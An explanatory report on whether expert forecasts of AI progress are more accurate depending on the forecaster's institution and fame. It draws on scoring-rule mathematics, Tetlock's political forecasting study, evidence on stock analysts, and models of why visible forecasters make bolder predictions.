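# How accurate expert predictions about AI progress are, by institutional position and public visibility

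## What is being compared and how predictions are scored

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are statements about what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and with what effect on work, science and security. The people who make them include professors, heads and staff of AI companies, government officials, think-tank researchers, and independents with no post in the field. Some are constantly in the news, while others have a few hundred readers. Their forecasts often differ by decades. Governments are starting to plan around these forecasts, so it would be useful to know whether a forecaster's workplace or fame helps predict whose forecasts come true.

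A legislator might have to decide whether to pay for a large retraining programme. At the hearing, a professor says that AI will not do most office work for twenty years. The head of an AI company says three years, a ministry official says ten, and an independent forecaster gives a 40% chance that it will happen within eight. Like most laypeople facing rival experts, the legislator cannot check the technical arguments. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can decide which expert is most credible, and listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments on each side, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records. A hearing provides plenty of arguments and credentials, some hints of bias, and almost no information about track records.

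There is also no obvious group to defer to. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of AI forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that "there are only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". Company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems, but they also need to raise money, which may bias their predictions. Published AI researchers understand the technology, but studying one type of algorithm doesn't prepare them well to judge trends across the field. Practised generalist forecasters have good records on near-term politics and economics, but most know less about AI.

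### Knowledge, position, visibility and credibility

People who talk about "leading experts" often conflate knowledge, institutional position, public visibility and credibility. Knowledge is what a person understands about AI. Institutional position is where the person works, which may be a university, an AI company, a government, a think tank or no institution at all. Public visibility is how much others quote, broadcast, search for or follow the person. Credibility is how much an audience believes the person, regardless of the person's forecasting record, so it depends on the audience as much as on the forecaster.

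A person can easily have knowledge, credibility or public visibility without the others. An engineer who trains models all day may have deep knowledge but no public visibility, while a columnist may be widely known without knowing much about the subject. An official may be highly credible to other officials and unknown to everyone else. Position can also help or hurt accuracy, since a job at an AI company lets a forecaster see unreleased systems early but also ties their salary to those systems' success.

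In practice the four overlap, which makes them hard to study. The head of a large AI company scores high on all of them, so simply comparing famous forecasters with obscure ones partly compares company heads with everyone else. To isolate the effect of fame, a researcher would want well-known and little-known people in the same kind of job to answer the same questions. Hardly anyone has such data for AI. Better data exist for political forecasters, and among them the famous ones did somewhat worse.

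Accuracy and forecasting skill are both separate from all four. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, points out that AI researchers have expertise in the subject but not in forecasting. The reverse is true of superforecasters, who are generalists certified for top accuracy in earlier, mostly geopolitical tournaments. The RAND team sees no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group's views on the arrival of human-level AI.

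### What makes a prediction scoreable

A prediction can be scored only if it includes an event, a date, a probability, and a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. "AI will transform medicine within a few years" can hardly turn out false, because the speaker hasn't defined a transformation, set a deadline, or said how likely it is. "There is a 35% chance that the US drug regulator will have approved a drug designed by AI by the end of 2028" comes close to being scoreable, though somebody still has to define "designed by AI" and choose the public record that will settle the question. Public figures most often leave out the probability, and a claim that something "could" happen is right whether or not it happens.

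Writing a rule to score a prediction usually changes the question being asked. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people or better. No regulator will certify when AGI arrives, so forecasting platforms substitute concrete tests. Sarma and colleagues note that these tests are narrower than most people's idea of AGI, and so probably make platform forecasts earlier than survey forecasts. 80,000 Hours finds the best-known question of this type, on the platform Metaculus, too strict because it demands general robotic abilities, and too loose because an AI could pass without being able to do most remote jobs. A 2022 tournament instead asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, which gives a clear answer but makes the question partly about Bostrom.

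Mistakes also occur when questions are resolved. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is about AI systems that make forecasts, but much of its advice applies to people. It reports repeated wrong or disputed resolutions on the betting site Polymarket, and error rates of 1 to 5% in one set of questions that software had resolved.

A larger limit is that nobody's forecast of AGI has been resolved. Existing scoring covers only nearer and narrower events, such as how well the best system does on a given benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for AI systems) by a given date. It is unclear whether accuracy on those questions carries over to forecasts of AGI.

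### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The most common measure is the Brier score, which goes back to work on weather forecasts in 1950. Write p for the stated probability, and x for the outcome, with x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it does not. For one question,

Brier score = (p − x)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose the event happens. A forecaster who said 0.8 earns (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who said 0.3 earns (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Had the event not happened, the scores would have been 0.64 and 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time.

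The squaring has a purpose. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score of a forecast p works out as

p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)²q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the term before it is smallest when p = q. So a forecaster does best, on average, by stating what she believes. If she believes 70% but says 90% to sound decisive, her expected score by her own estimate worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, the same as if she always said 50%. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property "proper". Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit.

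The main alternative is also proper:

Logarithmic score = −ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not.

Lower is again better. The two rules mostly agree on moderate forecasts and part company on confident mistakes.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
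| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

A Brier score can never exceed 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and is infinite when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that happens. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the 2022 tournament with the Bostrom question, reports that superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%. The Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, which are both very poor and not far apart. The logarithmic scores differ much more, at 3.77 and 2.45.

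The choice of scoring rule therefore matters. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), a review of the mathematics, explains that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Among large public platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. The two rules differ most on rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that when the true chance is below one half, a forecast of zero earns a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. If the true chance of some AI disaster is 1%, a person who calls it impossible will on average get a better Brier score than a person who says 3%. Under the logarithmic rule, the 3% forecast scores better on average, but a single wrongly resolved question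 can ruin an otherwise good record.

### Calibration and simple baselines

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely will happen. Calibration is a useful check on overconfidence, but a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a papal election among 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. One in a hundred becomes pope, so the calibration is perfect. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than the predicted 10%, so the calibration is worse. Yet the second forecast is more useful, and it has a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared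 with 0.0099 for the uniform forecast.

A standard breakdown, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set out in full, accounts for the difference:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of events that happened, so it depends only on the questions. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. In the papal example, uncertainty is 0.0099 for both forecasters. The uniform forecast has no calibration error and no discrimination. The informed forecast's calibration error worsens its score by 0.0005, and its discrimination improves it by 0.0019.

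The uncertainty term also explains why a Brier score means little without knowing how hard the questions were. A forecaster who knows only the base rate will score 0.25 on toss-ups and 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time, so anyone can get a good score by choosing easy questions. Skill on rare events also has little effect on the average. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are toss-ups and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but knows only the base rate for the toss-ups averages about 0.125, which is worse than the roughly 0.1 averaged by one who knows only the base rate for the rare events and is moderately good on the toss-ups. This is a problem for judging AI forecasts because a sudden jump in capability is the kind of rare event that policymakers would most like warning of.

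Forecasters have to be compared on the same questions, or at least with an adjustment for difficulty, and the comparison should include a simple baseline, a mechanical forecast such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". Researchers often report a skill score, the percentage by which a forecaster improves on the baseline's Brier score; a forecaster at 0.15 against a baseline at 0.20 has a skill of 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either "no change" or a continued trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. On AI benchmarks, where scores have been climbing fast, "no change" is probably too easy to beat, and a continued trend is the fairer baseline.

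### Why groups are hard to tell apart

Suppose academics and company staff answer the same questions, and the academics' mean Brier score is lower by 0.02. To see whether that could be luck, take the difference between the two groups' scores on each question, then the standard deviation of those differences, and divide it by the square root of the number of questions, n. The result is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for comparing two AI models on a test, and it works equally well for people. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap. If the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval excludes zero only when

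n > (1.96 × 0.20 / 0.02)² ≈ 384.

A spread of 0.20 is not unusual. Suppose one group always says 45% and the other always says 65% on questions that are true toss-ups. The group at 65% scores better by 0.18 when the event happens, and the group at 45% scores better by 0.22 when it doesn't. On average the group at 45% is ahead by 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A legislator would want to know that one group is off by 5 points and the other by 15, but it takes nearly 400 resolved questions to detect the difference.

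Even 384 questions are too few to detect the gap reliably. If the true gap is exactly 0.02, the observed gap will be smaller about half the time, and the study will miss it. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, Miller's formula gives about 785 questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate a lower figure, about 350, for AI forecasting agents measured against market prices, and roughly four times as many for a gap of 0.01. The number depends on how much spread one assumes, but it is at least in the hundreds.

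*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a mean Brier score of 0.157 for expert forecasters hired by Metaculus, based on 157 questions, with a standard error of 0.019. The standard error for this one group is as large as the gap in the example. The median score was only 0.0225, so a minority of questions with large errors accounts for most of the mean.

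In Metaculus' *comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, an employee of the platform simulates contests between a forecaster who knows the true probability of each event and others whose forecasts contain random error. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill is statistically significant less than half the time. With 50 questions, a forecaster who is off by 6.5 percentage points on average beats the one who knows the true probabilities about 24% of the time.

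Recruiting more forecasters does not increase the number of outcomes available for scoring them. A thousand academics who answer 40 questions give a precise estimate of what academics think, but their accuracy is still tested on only 40 outcomes. The median of many forecasts is also usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast, so comparing a panel's median with one famous person's forecast is not a like-for-like comparison.

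There are also few AI questions. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025, and only some of those were about AI. With 38 independent questions and the same spread as before, a gap would have to be about 0.064 for the interval to exclude zero. The organisers found no significant difference in accuracy between their groups, but with so few questions they could easily have missed a modest one.

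The questions are not independent. Benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge tend to rise together because the same improvements in the underlying models lift all of them. A forecaster's scores on all the questions therefore depend on how well they judged the general pace, which they may have got right by luck. If the score differences on each pair of questions have a correlation of r, n questions provide only as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.1, forty questions are equivalent to about eight independent ones, and no number of further questions would bring the total above ten. Asking about different subjects and different periods would reduce the correlation, but covering different periods takes years.

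### Three selection effects

Arithmetic assumes that the people and predictions under study are a fair sample. For AI they seldom are.

One distortion comes from who becomes an expert. People who expect AI to matter enormously are more likely to study it, and even more likely to join a company that is trying to build AGI. 80,000 Hours describes company leaders as "obviously selected to be bullish on AI", and suspects a milder version of the same effect among the volunteers who forecast AI on Metaculus. If company staff expect faster progress than academics do, the difference may have existed before they were hired. Selection also affects accuracy scores, because a group of optimists will score well when progress is fast, whether or not it has any insight, and badly when progress is slow. Separating insight from optimism requires questions on which the optimists should have expected less than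 everyone else, or a period when progress was slower than expected.

Survey results are also distorted when people with some views are more likely to respond than others. Suppose half of a field expects rapid progress and half does not, and 20% of the first half respond but only 10% of the second. Two thirds of the responses will then come from people who expect rapid progress. Sending the survey to more people does not correct this. Researchers can compare respondents with non-respondents on observable traits such as seniority or country, but they cannot observe non-respondents' opinions, which matter most here.

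The remaining distortion is that people remember some predictions more than others, which does the most damage to judgements about famous forecasters. Paleka and colleagues note that news coverage favours events that happened over the many that unsurprisingly did not, and memory for predictions has a similar bias. If 200 commentators each make one bold claim with a 5% chance of coming true, about ten will be right by luck. Those ten will be interviewed about their predictions, while few people will look up the other 190. A forecaster can also be remembered for decades for a single spectacular miss while their ordinary successes are ignored. A fair record has to include every prediction a person made over some period, collected by a rule that doesn't depend on how the predictions turned out.

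## Fame and accuracy among political and financial forecasters

The best evidence on whether famous forecasters do worse than obscure ones comes from politics. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who analysed politics and economics for a living to estimate the probabilities of future events, and he scored their forecasts for about twenty years. The results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) support weaker versions of the two popular claims it is usually cited for: that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, and that the famous ones are the worst.

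### How Tetlock ran the study

The panel had 284 members, some of them journalists. Tetlock drew the panel from "academia, government, and think tanks", according to the book's opening chapter, excerpted in Barnes & Noble's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*. Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment* that the members typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years' experience. All took part anonymously, so they had no audience to impress.

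Each question offered three possible outcomes, and a panel member divided ten points among them. In one of Collins's examples, the outcomes are that a country's economic growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. An answer of 7, 2 and 1 meant probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Members answered questions on their own specialities and on subjects they knew little about, so Tetlock could compare specialists with well-informed outsiders.

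Published accounts differ on the study's size. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in their lead essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), put it at some 28,000 predictions, while Colvin's *Ditch the 'Experts'* gives 82,361. The larger figure almost certainly counts each option separately, since at three probabilities per question it would amount to about 27,450 predictions.

Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination, and compared them with mechanical forecasts: a "chimp" that gives every outcome a one-in-three chance, a simple extrapolation rule that predicts more of the same, and formal statistical models that use more of the available data.

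### Results by background

The average panel member did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than extrapolation. Colvin reports that the best experts could explain no more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while crude rules explained 25 to 30% and sophisticated models 47%. Overconfidence was a large part of the problem. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. Forecasts that far off score no better than always saying 50%, as in the earlier worked example.

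Credentials and experience barely affected accuracy. The Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Fame v. Accuracy in Persuasion* (2009) reproduces a column in which Nicholas Kristof quotes Tetlock as finding that it made "virtually no difference" whether panel members had doctorates, how many years they had worked, or whether they were economists, political scientists, journalists or historians. Policy experience and access to classified information made no difference either. Both are rough proxies for having worked in government, so this is some evidence that institutional position is a poor guide to accuracy in political forecasting. The evidence is limited because almost everyone on the panel was already a seasoned professional. Comparing people with doctorates to the few colleagues without them cannot show how much training would help someone who starts with none.

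Specialists also did about as well outside their own field as inside it. Knowledge seems to help only up to a point, which Gardner and Tetlock place at roughly the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper or magazine.

Colvin is wrong to conclude from this that an ordinary reader's judgement is as good as an expert's. The non-specialists who matched the specialists were professionals forecasting outside their own subject. The study's only laypeople were psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, who did far worse than the experts and worse than chance.

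### Foxes and hedgehogs

Good forecasters differed from bad ones in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs, who know one big thing, explain most events with a single theory. They tend to add argument after argument in its support, and they often call outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes know many small things, borrow from several theories, and qualify what they say.

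Foxes, who draw on many ideas, had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. Gardner and Tetlock write that hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes beat it and occasionally beat extrapolation, though not by much. LeCompte notes in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* that even the best foxes lost badly to the statistical models. Political ideology did not matter, since left-wing and right-wing hedgehogs both did poorly.

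Hedgehogs were less accurate mostly because they predicted too much change. Tetlock's *The problem with punditry* reports that "boomsters" gave an average probability of 65% to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while "doomsters" gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. If each scenario is treated as a yes-or-no question, these forecasts have expected Brier scores of about 0.38 and 0.44, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

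Hedgehogs were also slow to learn from mistakes. Tetlock asked panel members how likely various events would be if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was. From their answers he calculated how far they should change their minds once the outcome was known. After a wrong forecast, foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. If the evidence called for a drop in confidence from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would drop to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to about 74%. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs moved further than foxes, covering 80% of the required distance compared with 60%.

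Imagining a scenario in detail made everyone, especially foxes, think it more likely. After a scenario exercise, the probabilities foxes gave to mutually exclusive outcomes could add up to well over 100%.

### What Tetlock found about fame

The journalists Colvin, Kristof and Begley, the last in *Why pundits get things wrong*, reported that fame was the only trait that predicted accuracy, and that more famous experts were less accurate. The book's own claim, quoted in Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*, is narrower because it concerns only overconfidence. It describes experts in demand as "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight". An overconfident forecaster can still score well overall if their discrimination is good enough.

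Tetlock makes the broader claim in his article that hedgehogs "make more mistakes, but they pile up more hits on Google". This connects fame with error through thinking style, since hedgehogs are both less accurate and better known. Google hits are also a crude measure of fame. Google dates from 1998, so for many of the forecasts the hits reflect how well known the forecaster was years later.

The effects are modest. Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs* reproduces a passage in which Tetlock reports that experts who argued in "on the one hand, on the other hand" terms were less overconfident (r = 0.37) and less prominent (r = 0.28). The correlation r runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship). If these traits follow bell curves, the less balanced thinker in a random pair of experts will be the more prominent about 59% of the time.

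If thinking style were the only link between fame and overconfidence, the correlation between them would be about 0.37 × 0.28 ≈ 0.10, and the more famous of two experts would be the more overconfident one about 53% of the time. The true correlation could well be stronger, since fame and overconfidence may be linked in other ways. LeCompte says the direct correlation is positive but gives no figure. Either way, a correlation of this kind describes a tendency across hundreds of people and is a poor guide to any one of them.

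Tetlock thinks causation between overconfidence and fame runs in both directions. Overconfident experts may be more quotable, and they may also work harder to get quoted. He asks readers to imagine a television producer choosing between a guest who predicts an Islamist coup in Saudi Arabia and one who explains that the monarchy has weaknesses but that coups are rare. The producer picks the first. Both explanations, however, describe overconfidence leading to fame, and neither implies that fame damages judgement.

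Some hedgehogs also said in their defence that they were playing to reporters or trying to move opinion, rather than trying to be accurate. LeCompte reports that this motive was unrelated to thinking style or accuracy. The panel was anonymous, so the overconfidence appeared in forecasts that no producer would ever see, which also counts against this defence. Public forecasts could be bolder still if bold claims help a career, a possibility that economists have modelled formally.

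### Were the questions too hard?

The economist Bryan Caplan admired Tetlock's book but thought it undersold experts, an objection he first made on Econlib (2005). Tetlock explains in his methodological appendix that each question had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. A question counts as dumb when specialists think the answer is obvious, so the test removed the questions on which experts agree and are usually right. In Caplan's reading, Tetlock showed that experts are overconfident about controversial matters but didn't test their core knowledge.

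Two years later, in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, Caplan added that the answer format made the chimp's random guesses look more accurate. A random guesser choosing among three sensible ranges for economic growth is right a third of the time, but might say 300% if asked to name a figure without being given any ranges.

A made-up example shows how much the choice of questions can matter. Suppose experts put an average of 40% on the correct outcome for contested questions and 95% for settled ones, while the chimp always puts 33%. On a test with only contested questions, the experts average 40% against the chimp's 33%, so they look barely better than chance. On a test with equal numbers of both, the same experts average 67.5% against 33%.

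Tetlock's book addresses question difficulty mainly in reply to hedgehogs who complained that the scoring was unfair. LeCompte summarises the answers. Adjusting for difficulty helped foxes and hedgehogs alike, so hedgehogs did not catch up. Extra credit for bold predictions that came true did not close the gap either, because hedgehogs missed too often when they were boldest. Partial credit for near misses closed it only when the credit was implausibly generous. The economist John Cochrane later defended hedgehogs, and Gardner and Tetlock replied in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the book and a 2010 symposium had already considered each of his arguments.

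These replies defend the comparison between foxes and hedgehogs, who faced the same questions, but they don't answer Caplan's point about how good experts are overall. The economist Robin Hanson commented under Caplan's first post that the idea was a fine hypothesis and that he hoped somebody would test it. But Caplan's objection doesn't explain why the extrapolation rule did slightly better than the experts on the same hard questions. Experts who know a subject well should at least be able to notice when "more of the same" is the best available forecast.

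Other critics disagree about what to conclude. Buturovic (2010), in *Putting political experts to the test*, argues that people who cannot predict economic growth within a broad range should not be trusted to run public policy, and that technocracy would be worse than government by chimpanzee. This conclusion goes well beyond the data, since Tetlock did not test forecasts of what policies would do, and the students did worse than the experts. Quirk (2010), in *The trouble with experts*, thinks that experts have a great deal of useful advice to give, and that the main problem is politicians who seize on the most extreme experts and ignore what the rest agree on. If he is right, the famous experts are a misleading sample of their profession.

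A further criticism, made by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita in *Judging Judgment* (2010), is that Tetlock picked people for how many facts they knew rather than for their command of theory or method. Bueno de Mesquita, who builds forecasting models based on game theory, cites hundreds of published predictions in which his own models and similar ones did well, although he acknowledges that rival models beat his in one large test on European Union decisions. Gardner and Tetlock largely concede the point, because their experts worked alone and without models, which is not the best way to forecast. The poor results therefore apply to unaided judgement, which is also what most public commentary consists of.

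### Finance, where results arrive quickly

Financial markets seem well suited to repeating Tetlock's test, because price movements show within months whether most predictions were right. The evidence on television personalities looks much like his. Smith and Wooten cite a report that betting against the "buy" recommendations of Jim Cramer, who hosts an American stock-picking show, could yield 25% in the first month. They add that the grades sites such as PunditTracker gave to public predictions suggest that some of the most famous pundits are also among the worst. The Cramer figure may reflect his viewers' buying as much as the quality of his advice. If thousands of people buy a stock the morning after he praises it, the price will overshoot and then fall back, even when the advice was reasonable.

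Stock analysts are a better test because the public hardly notices their fame. Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* polls money managers and names the winners to its All-America team. *Are Stars' Opinions Worth More?* (Fang and Yasuda, 2014) found that these star analysts' recommendations earned investors higher returns than their colleagues' did. The stars had been doing better even before they won the title, so it reflected some real skill and did not just move prices. However, *Are the Wall Street Analyst Rankings Popularity Contests?* (Emery and Li, 2009) examined the same poll and a *Wall Street Journal* ranking, and concluded that both are largely popularity contests.

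Even a mixed result is much more favorable to famous forecasters than Tetlock's, as one would expect, because anyone can compare analysts' numerical forecasts with the earnings companies report each quarter. An analyst who covers 15 companies gets 60 results a year, while a commentator who makes one ten-year forecast about Saudi Arabia gives the public a single result per decade. With the same spread as in the earlier examples, about 60 independent results are enough to distinguish a gap of 0.05 from luck. Earnings within an industry rise and fall together, so it takes longer than a year, but skill should start to show within a few years.

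The link between fame and accuracy also depends on who confers the fame. The money managers who vote in the poll lose money when they follow bad advice, so they have more reason to care about accuracy than television viewers, who lose nothing when a guest is wrong. But the managers also value analysts for returning calls and arranging meetings with company executives, which helps explain how popularity could influence a ranking meant to reward accuracy.

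Quick feedback improves forecasters as well as their reputations. Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals studied, because they make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Election forecasting is an intermediate case. Nate Silver became famous largely by forecasting the American presidential elections of 2008 and 2012 accurately, and Smith and Wooten observe that the public tends to treat such accurate pundits as outliers. His fame followed his record, but two elections are a short record, and state results are too closely related to count as separate tests.

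Some well-known economists also think like foxes. Begley, quoted on the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog, names Robert Shiller, who warned of both the technology and housing bubbles, and Larry Summers, who gave the president numerical probabilities when he briefed him. These cases show that famous people can reason carefully, but not how often they do, since Begley chose them already knowing the outcomes.

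### How far the findings apply to AI

AI forecasting resembles both political and financial forecasting. Forecasts of benchmark scores resolve within months, so a forecaster could in principle earn a reputation on them, as a stock analyst does. Forecasts of AGI, mass unemployment or catastrophe are closer to Tetlock's ten-year questions, and these are the ones that make people famous. The later tournaments that identified superforecasters provide little evidence about such long-range forecasts, because their questions generally resolved in less than a year (AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

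Journalists probably choose AI commentators much as they choose political ones. A guest who says that AI is a bubble, or that it will abolish office work in three years, makes better television than one who gives a 40% chance of that happening within eight years. This is a reason to expect famous AI forecasters to be somewhat more overconfident than others. Tetlock found that both boomsters and doomsters overclaimed, so his results give no reason to expect this overconfidence on only one side of the AI debate.

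It is uncertain whether overconfidence will make famous AI forecasters less accurate, because that depends on how often dramatic change happens. Tetlock's hedgehogs did badly because they kept predicting upheaval in a world that mostly stayed the same. Suppose a bold forecaster always gives dramatic change an 80% chance and a cautious one always gives it 30%. If change happens 15% of the time, as with the boomsters' scenarios, the expected Brier scores are 0.55 for the bold forecaster and 0.15 for the cautious one, where lower is better. If it happens 60% of the time, the bold forecaster does better, with 0.28 against 0.33. AI capabilities have recently been closer to the second case. For example, forecasters gave low probabilities to AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad before it reached that standard. The social effects of AI may turn out closer to the first case, because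 employment and institutions usually change slowly. A famous person who makes bold predictions about both could therefore be right about benchmarks but wrong about jobs.

The findings on institutional position are even harder to apply to AI forecasts. Access to classified information did not help Tetlock's experts, but seeing unreleased AI systems may still help company staff. Secret cables about a foreign government are only indirect evidence of what it will do in five years, while an engineer who has tested next spring's model already knows part of what AI will be able to do by then. That advantage should shrink as the forecast reaches further ahead. Tetlock's panel also included no one comparable to the head of an AI company, who is forecasting a product that he is building, selling and raising money for. His statements can influence the outcome, and a study of people who watched other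 countries' politics from the outside cannot show how that affects accuracy.

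## Why visible forecasters may make bolder predictions: formal models

Tetlock found that the political experts in greatest demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues, but this correlation doesn't show why fame and boldness go together. Bold forecasters may become famous after one lucky prediction, forecasters may exaggerate on purpose because attention benefits them, or journalists may seek out people who were already bold. These explanations imply different patterns in who exaggerates and when. The models and nearly all the data come from economic forecasting.

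### How a poor forecaster can earn a great reputation

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. To see how, suppose forecasters have to predict a number x, such as how far inflation will be from its usual level, and x follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each forecaster sees a clue, s = x + e, where the error e is independent of x and has the same distribution. Half of the variation in s is noise, so the best estimate of x is s/2. A careful forecaster reports s/2, while a bold one ignores the noise and reports s.

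The careful forecaster's error is s/2 − x = (e − x)/2, which gives a mean squared error of (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The bold forecaster's error is s − x = e, with a mean squared error of 1. The careful forecaster comes within 0.5 of the outcome 52% of the time, compared with 38% for the bold forecaster.

Suppose x turns out to be 3, a very rare event. The bold forecaster is within 0.5 of it if e is between −0.5 and 0.5, which has a probability of about 0.38. The careful forecaster is within 0.5 if (3 + e)/2 is between 2.5 and 3.5. This requires e to be between 2 and 4, which has a probability of about 0.02. If the two types are equally common, about 94% of the forecasters who came within 0.5 are bold. Even if only one forecaster in ten is bold, they make up about 65% of that group, so the worse forecasters get most of the fame.

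The example assumes that everyone's clues are equally good. A forecaster with a much better clue, with an error variance of 0.25, would have a best estimate of 0.8s and a mean squared error of only 0.2. When x is 3, she would come within 0.5 of it about 40% of the time, almost exactly as often as the bold forecaster. An audience that sees only that one success cannot tell the two apart, and has to consider how common each type is. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) found in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that individual professional forecasters typically over-react to news, so the bold type is probably common in economics.

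The exact probabilities also depend on the bell curves. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that very large errors in expert forecasts appear to be much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

### The Wall Street Journal data

Denrell and Fang tested their argument on the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. They used seven consecutive half-yearly surveys, each with about 50 economists, according to the podcast Freakonomics. They counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction, according to a hostile review on the trading blog Daily Speculations that quotes their measure. For each economist, they calculated how often an extreme forecast coincided with an extreme outcome. Economists with a higher rate of these successes tended to have larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53.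 If both measures follow bell curves, then in a random pair of economists, the one with the higher success rate will be less accurate on average about 68% of the time.

In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell said that the economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. Their forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Denrell also described Sung Won Sohn, who came first in the last survey by predicting high inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous surveys. The Wall Street Journal later congratulated Sohn and four other economists on their January 2024 forecasts, but one more success is weak evidence of his skill without the forecasts he made in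 between.

The review objects that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that economists who often stray from the average will naturally have more extreme successes and larger errors. The second objection mostly restates Denrell and Fang's own explanation. The short period is a more serious problem, because three years contain few independent economic surprises, and bold forecasters might have done well in a more turbulent period. The 20% threshold is also low. If the average prediction for inflation is 2%, a forecast of 2.5% counts as extreme, so the data mostly cover moderate surprises and are weaker evidence about crashes or technological breakthroughs.

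Denrell chose this survey because he thought its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) uses the same survey as an example of a contest, because the newspaper typically rewards the most accurate forecaster with a write-up. Some of the bold economists may therefore have been exaggerating deliberately.

### When boldness pays

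An audience that checks forecasts only after a dramatic event encourages exaggeration. The Brier score rewards honesty only if every forecast counts. If forecasts count only when the event happens, a forecaster who gave it probability p always scores (1 − p)². Lower scores are better, so her best answer is p = 1, however unlikely she thinks the event is. According to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that the forecaster is not penalized for exaggerating as long as the calamity doesn't happen, because nobody checks.

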